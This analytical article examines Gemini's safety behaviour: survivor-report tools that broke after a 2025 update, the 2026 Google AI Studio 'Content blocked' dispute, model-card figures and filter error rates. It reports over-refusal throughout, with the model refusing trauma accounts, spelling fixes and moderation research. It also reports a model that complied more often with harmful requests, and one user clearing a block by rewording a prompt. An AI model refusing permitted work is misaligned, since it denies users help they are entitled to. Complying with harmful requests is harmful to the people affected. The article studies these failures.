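Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Australia, built tools that used Gemini to turn survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. The tools stopped working after Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on May 6, 2025. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, Darcy told The Register, a technology news site, that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the tools, and that some got stuck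 partway through interviews with clients. InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with PTSD or a history of abuse, also became unusable. Its users got messages saying their experiences were too explicit to process.

Techzine attributed the failure to safety settings that no longer worked. But in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a first-hand forum account that appears to be Darcy's, the developer wrote that the model answered "I can't help with that" or gave hollow boilerplate even with every filter disabled. Those replies point to a model refusal, because an adjustable filter removes text and doesn't write replies.

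Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated three days after the model's release, named "over-refusals and tone" as the main safety limitations and said that refusals could still seem "preachy".

It's less clear that the May update made refusals more common overall. In automated tests, the May version's text broke Google's content policies slightly less often than the March version's. The violation rate was 8.6 percentage points below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's for the May version and 7.0 points below it for the March version. But the score for following instructions while staying safe also improved more in the May version, by 10.9 points compared with 4.3 for the March version. The model card has no separate score for over-refusal, and a model could get much worse at handling accounts of rape without changing these averages.

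A written refusal doesn't prove that the model made the decision, either. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, TKR_Josh described using an image model on Vertex AI with all the filters off and getting a stock refusal even after the model had written that it would make the picture. If that description is right, some other part of the system may sometimes supply the refusal. A model refusal is still the best explanation of Darcy's case. The code returned with the answer could have helped to settle it, but the forum post doesn't include that code.

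Developers had accessed the March version through a dated name, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", and many took the date to mean the model wouldn't change. According to a reply to the survivors' post, Google silently redirected that name to the May version. An app could therefore start refusing its users without any change to its code, and its developer couldn't go back to the version that had worked.

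Another reply objected that the May version was only for testing and feedback. That is a fair argument against running a service for vulnerable people on a preview, but Google could have announced the switch or kept the March version available for a few weeks. The developer said they had met with Google staff several times and were arranging a contract worth five figures a month. According to Techzine, Google confirmed that it knew of the report but didn't explain the change. Developers protesting the redirect added "Still silence from Google" to the title of their own thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*.

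### The Google AI Studio dispute

In 2026, a different complaint dominated Google's developer forum. Previously, when a safety check flagged a response in Google AI Studio, generation stopped and the user could keep the text already on the screen. Around March 10 or 11, according to the forum user Balinor, AI Studio began replacing the whole response with the words "Content blocked". *Feedback regarding strict Safety Filters in Google AI Studio* objects that users can therefore no longer edit the flagged text.

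In *Content blocked bug*, someone replying for Google called this a "safety check related update", though some users assumed it was a bug. The Gemini model itself had probably not become much stricter. Many of the complaints were about Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate of policy violations in text was within 0.1 percentage points of its predecessor's, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published the month before.

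The reported examples include a waiter recommending wine to two adults and a question about whether a man drilling through his floor could damage a neighbor's ceiling. One user in the main thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, couldn't get spelling mistakes in their own writing corrected, although the consumer Gemini app corrected the same text.

In *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don’t actually work?*, a user asked what the settings were for if "Off" made no difference. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google AI Studio, replied that they were "a very old set of safety filters". He wrote that Google had kept them as a fallback for early models such as Gemini 1, and that they were "no longer applicable in most cases".

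This explains why moving the sliders didn't help. Users quoted labels such as "Prohibited content" and "OtherBlock", which match the codes for blocks that the thresholds don't control. But the reply is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, which still presented the thresholds as working settings in October 2026. Kilpatrick may have meant only that the filters rarely matter now that they are off by default. He didn't describe the check that was erasing the answers.

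Other replies from Google added little. According to users in *Why aren't the developers providing any comments about the new censorship system?*, Kilpatrick asked people to send feedback from inside Google AI Studio, and another employee said that the filter blocks dangerous content. But one user in the thread found that removing the words "from star wars" from a prompt cleared a "prohibited content" block, which suggests that the filter also enforces a copyright rule. Kilpatrick later posted in the main thread, but about a separate problem with error messages.

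Users also argued that Google was contradicting its own terms of service. One wrote in the main thread that the terms make developers responsible for their safety settings, while Google overrides those settings and deletes the result. This is a weak argument about the contract, because a developer can be responsible for the adjustable filters while Google applies others. It is a much better argument about the design of the page, because most people will conclude that a control is broken if they set it to "Off" and the next answer is removed for safety reasons.

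A user in the thread found that Google's terms from December 18, 2025, almost three months before the dispute began, already included the clause that its developer services are "not for consumer use". Some other users had suspected that Google added the clause in response to the protest.

### Charges for erased answers

The check can block a response after the model has written it, so users lost part of their daily quota on answers they never saw. Paying API users reported being charged for them too. Long answers make this worse because one sentence can get a whole chapter blocked, and the user then has to pay for another attempt.

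One user in the main thread proposed that the billing system check only the block code and charge nothing for blocked requests, so nobody at Google would have to read private prompts. This seems workable, but Google would still pay for the computing, and people could probe the filter for weaknesses more cheaply. Google could limit that risk by capping the number of refunds per account.

A user in the thread pointed out that people can use the thumbs-down button to report a block to Google as a mistake. Nothing in the discussion suggests that a report restores the lost quota.

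### More blocks in Russian and Persian

Several users thought the check was stricter in languages other than English. An Iranian user reported in the main thread that one request failed as "OtherBlock" in Persian but went through in English, even when sent several times. The user concluded that Google applies different policies to different nationalities. The test doesn't support that, because only the language changed and the user was presumably in the same place throughout.

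Google lists an unsupported language as one possible reason for the code OTHER, so the Persian block may have had nothing to do with harm. But the user had been working in Google AI Studio for a year, which makes that explanation less likely.

A Russian speaker in the thread said innocent sentences were blocked because they contained words with two meanings. The Russian for laundry can also mean underwear, and the word for a hair tie is slang for a condom. Another user got a "Prohibited content" block for a sentence with no obvious double meaning. It was in capitals and was about the quality of a JPG image after compression.

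A filter trained on less Russian than English might well rely too much on individual words, but the users' tests can't confirm this. Gemini writes a new response each time, so a filter on its output may be checking a different scene in English than in Russian. A fairer test would run the same passages, professionally translated, through the system many times in each language and count the blocks.

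### How far did the change reach?

The dispute was mainly about Google AI Studio, and users gave conflicting accounts of the API. In the main thread, one user said the filter was "on the API" too. Another said their own app didn't have it, but didn't say how the app connected to Gemini. In *Content blocked bug*, one person had trouble only with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a user in the main thread reported blocks on every model.

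Billing causes part of the confusion because people can use a paid API key inside Google AI Studio, so a complaint about API charges may come from someone typing into the web page. The best evidence that developers' own products were affected is the 2026 thread about translating novels through the Gemini API, where a user also described whole responses disappearing instead of stopping partway. The API therefore probably had the same kind of block, but the thread doesn't show that Google changed both services in March.

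By November 20, 2026, the main thread had 322 replies and 22,303 views, according to a list of related topics below a post by Balinor. The reply count overstates how many people had a problem, because many posts are just a "daily reminder" addressed to Kilpatrick. The participants are also self-selected, and most are fiction writers and role-players, who are more likely than most developers to write violent or romantic scenes.

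A few users were happier. One wrote in the thread that the filter felt less harsh than it had two months earlier, although this person used the consumer app. In *Feedback*, a role-player said Gemini was the role-play community's favorite model. These posts are no more representative than the complaints. The reports show that Google's checks erased a good deal of apparently harmless text, but they don't show how often this happened.

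### The case that the safeguards are too loose

Forums are an even worse guide to whether the filters are too loose, since someone who asks for harmful text and gets it is unlikely to complain. One exception is *Urgent Concern Regarding NSFW Image Generation and User Safety in Gemini*, in which a user warned that Gemini could make revealing pictures of real people without their consent.

Google's own tests are more useful. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then in preview, showed that the model did worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, Google attributed some of the apparent violations to false positives in the testing, but said the model also sometimes produced content that broke the rules when a user explicitly asked for it. The model had become better at following instructions, including bad ones, and Google acknowledged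 a "tension" between following instructions and safety on sensitive topics.

Google has since published results for several Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (all 2026) each compare a model with its predecessor. The figures below are changes in percentage points, and an increase in any column means the newer model did worse.

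| Model | Compared with | Policy violations in text | Violations across languages | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | -1.35 | -5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

Unjustified refusals rose slightly every time, even though Google said it had trained Gemini 3.6 Flash to minimize refusals for beneficial uses. Gemini 3.7 Flash got worse on both text violations and unjustified refusals, so the same release can make a model looser on some requests and stricter on others.

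The multilingual result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most worrying. Google calls the 5.4-point rise a slight regression, but it's nearly as large as the improvement two models earlier. The test counts rule-breaking text that the model produced, whereas Russian and Persian speakers complained that Google blocked harmless text. People who write in languages other than English could plausibly face more of both problems.

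Google staff reviewed the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Separate specialists tried to provoke harmful answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash and found its content safety similar to or better than Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini 3.8 Flash also met Google's launch requirements for child safety.

But the cards give only changes, not the underlying rates. A rise of 5.4 points could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%, which would require very different precautions. A developer deciding whether to leave the filters off can't tell from these figures how many harmful responses to expect. Google also revises its tests between cards, so adding up the changes wouldn't give a reliable trend.

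### How both errors can occur at once

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke Google's rules more often than its predecessor, but the model was also too strict for one group of researchers. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, 2026) describes their attempts to use it through the API to judge how heavily other AI models' responses had been moderated. All of the attempts were blocked for safety reasons. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed all of the same tasks.

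This is close to the content moderation work that Google recommends Gemini for. Unless the researchers had turned the adjustable filters on, a built-in protection or the model itself was probably responsible. The comparison covers one task, so it is weak evidence of how the three models handle ordinary requests.

The two kinds of error can come from different parts of the system. With the adjustable filters off, the model may write hateful text that no filter stops, while the child-safety filter wrongly blocks a harmless bedtime scene. The filters don't influence what the model writes, so a false alarm doesn't make it less likely to produce harmful text.

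Even a single filter makes both errors. Suppose that Gemini writes a million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any filter that looks for something rare:

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful responses caught | 90% | 60% |
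| Share of harmless responses blocked | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful responses that get through | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless responses blocked | 9,990 | 999 |

At the stricter threshold, about 92% of the blocks are mistakes, even though 99% of harmless responses get through. One user in the main Google AI Studio thread estimated that at least 70% of their blocks were false positives. A filter that judges nearly all text correctly could still produce that rate. The looser threshold lets through almost 9,000 more harmless responses, but also four times as many harmful ones. Google would need a more accurate filter to reduce both kinds of error at once.

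The user's estimate also has a weakness, because it relied partly on blocked requests usually succeeding on the second or third try. A successful retry shows that the request was acceptable, but the first response may have contained something that the next one didn't. The user can't check, because Google erases the blocked text.

Researchers could separate these causes by sending the same harmless and harmful prompts to one fixed model version several times at every threshold, and recording the codes as well as the text. The codes would show roughly how many failures came from each part of the system. Harmful answers with the threshold set to OFF would show how much the default setting relies on the model.
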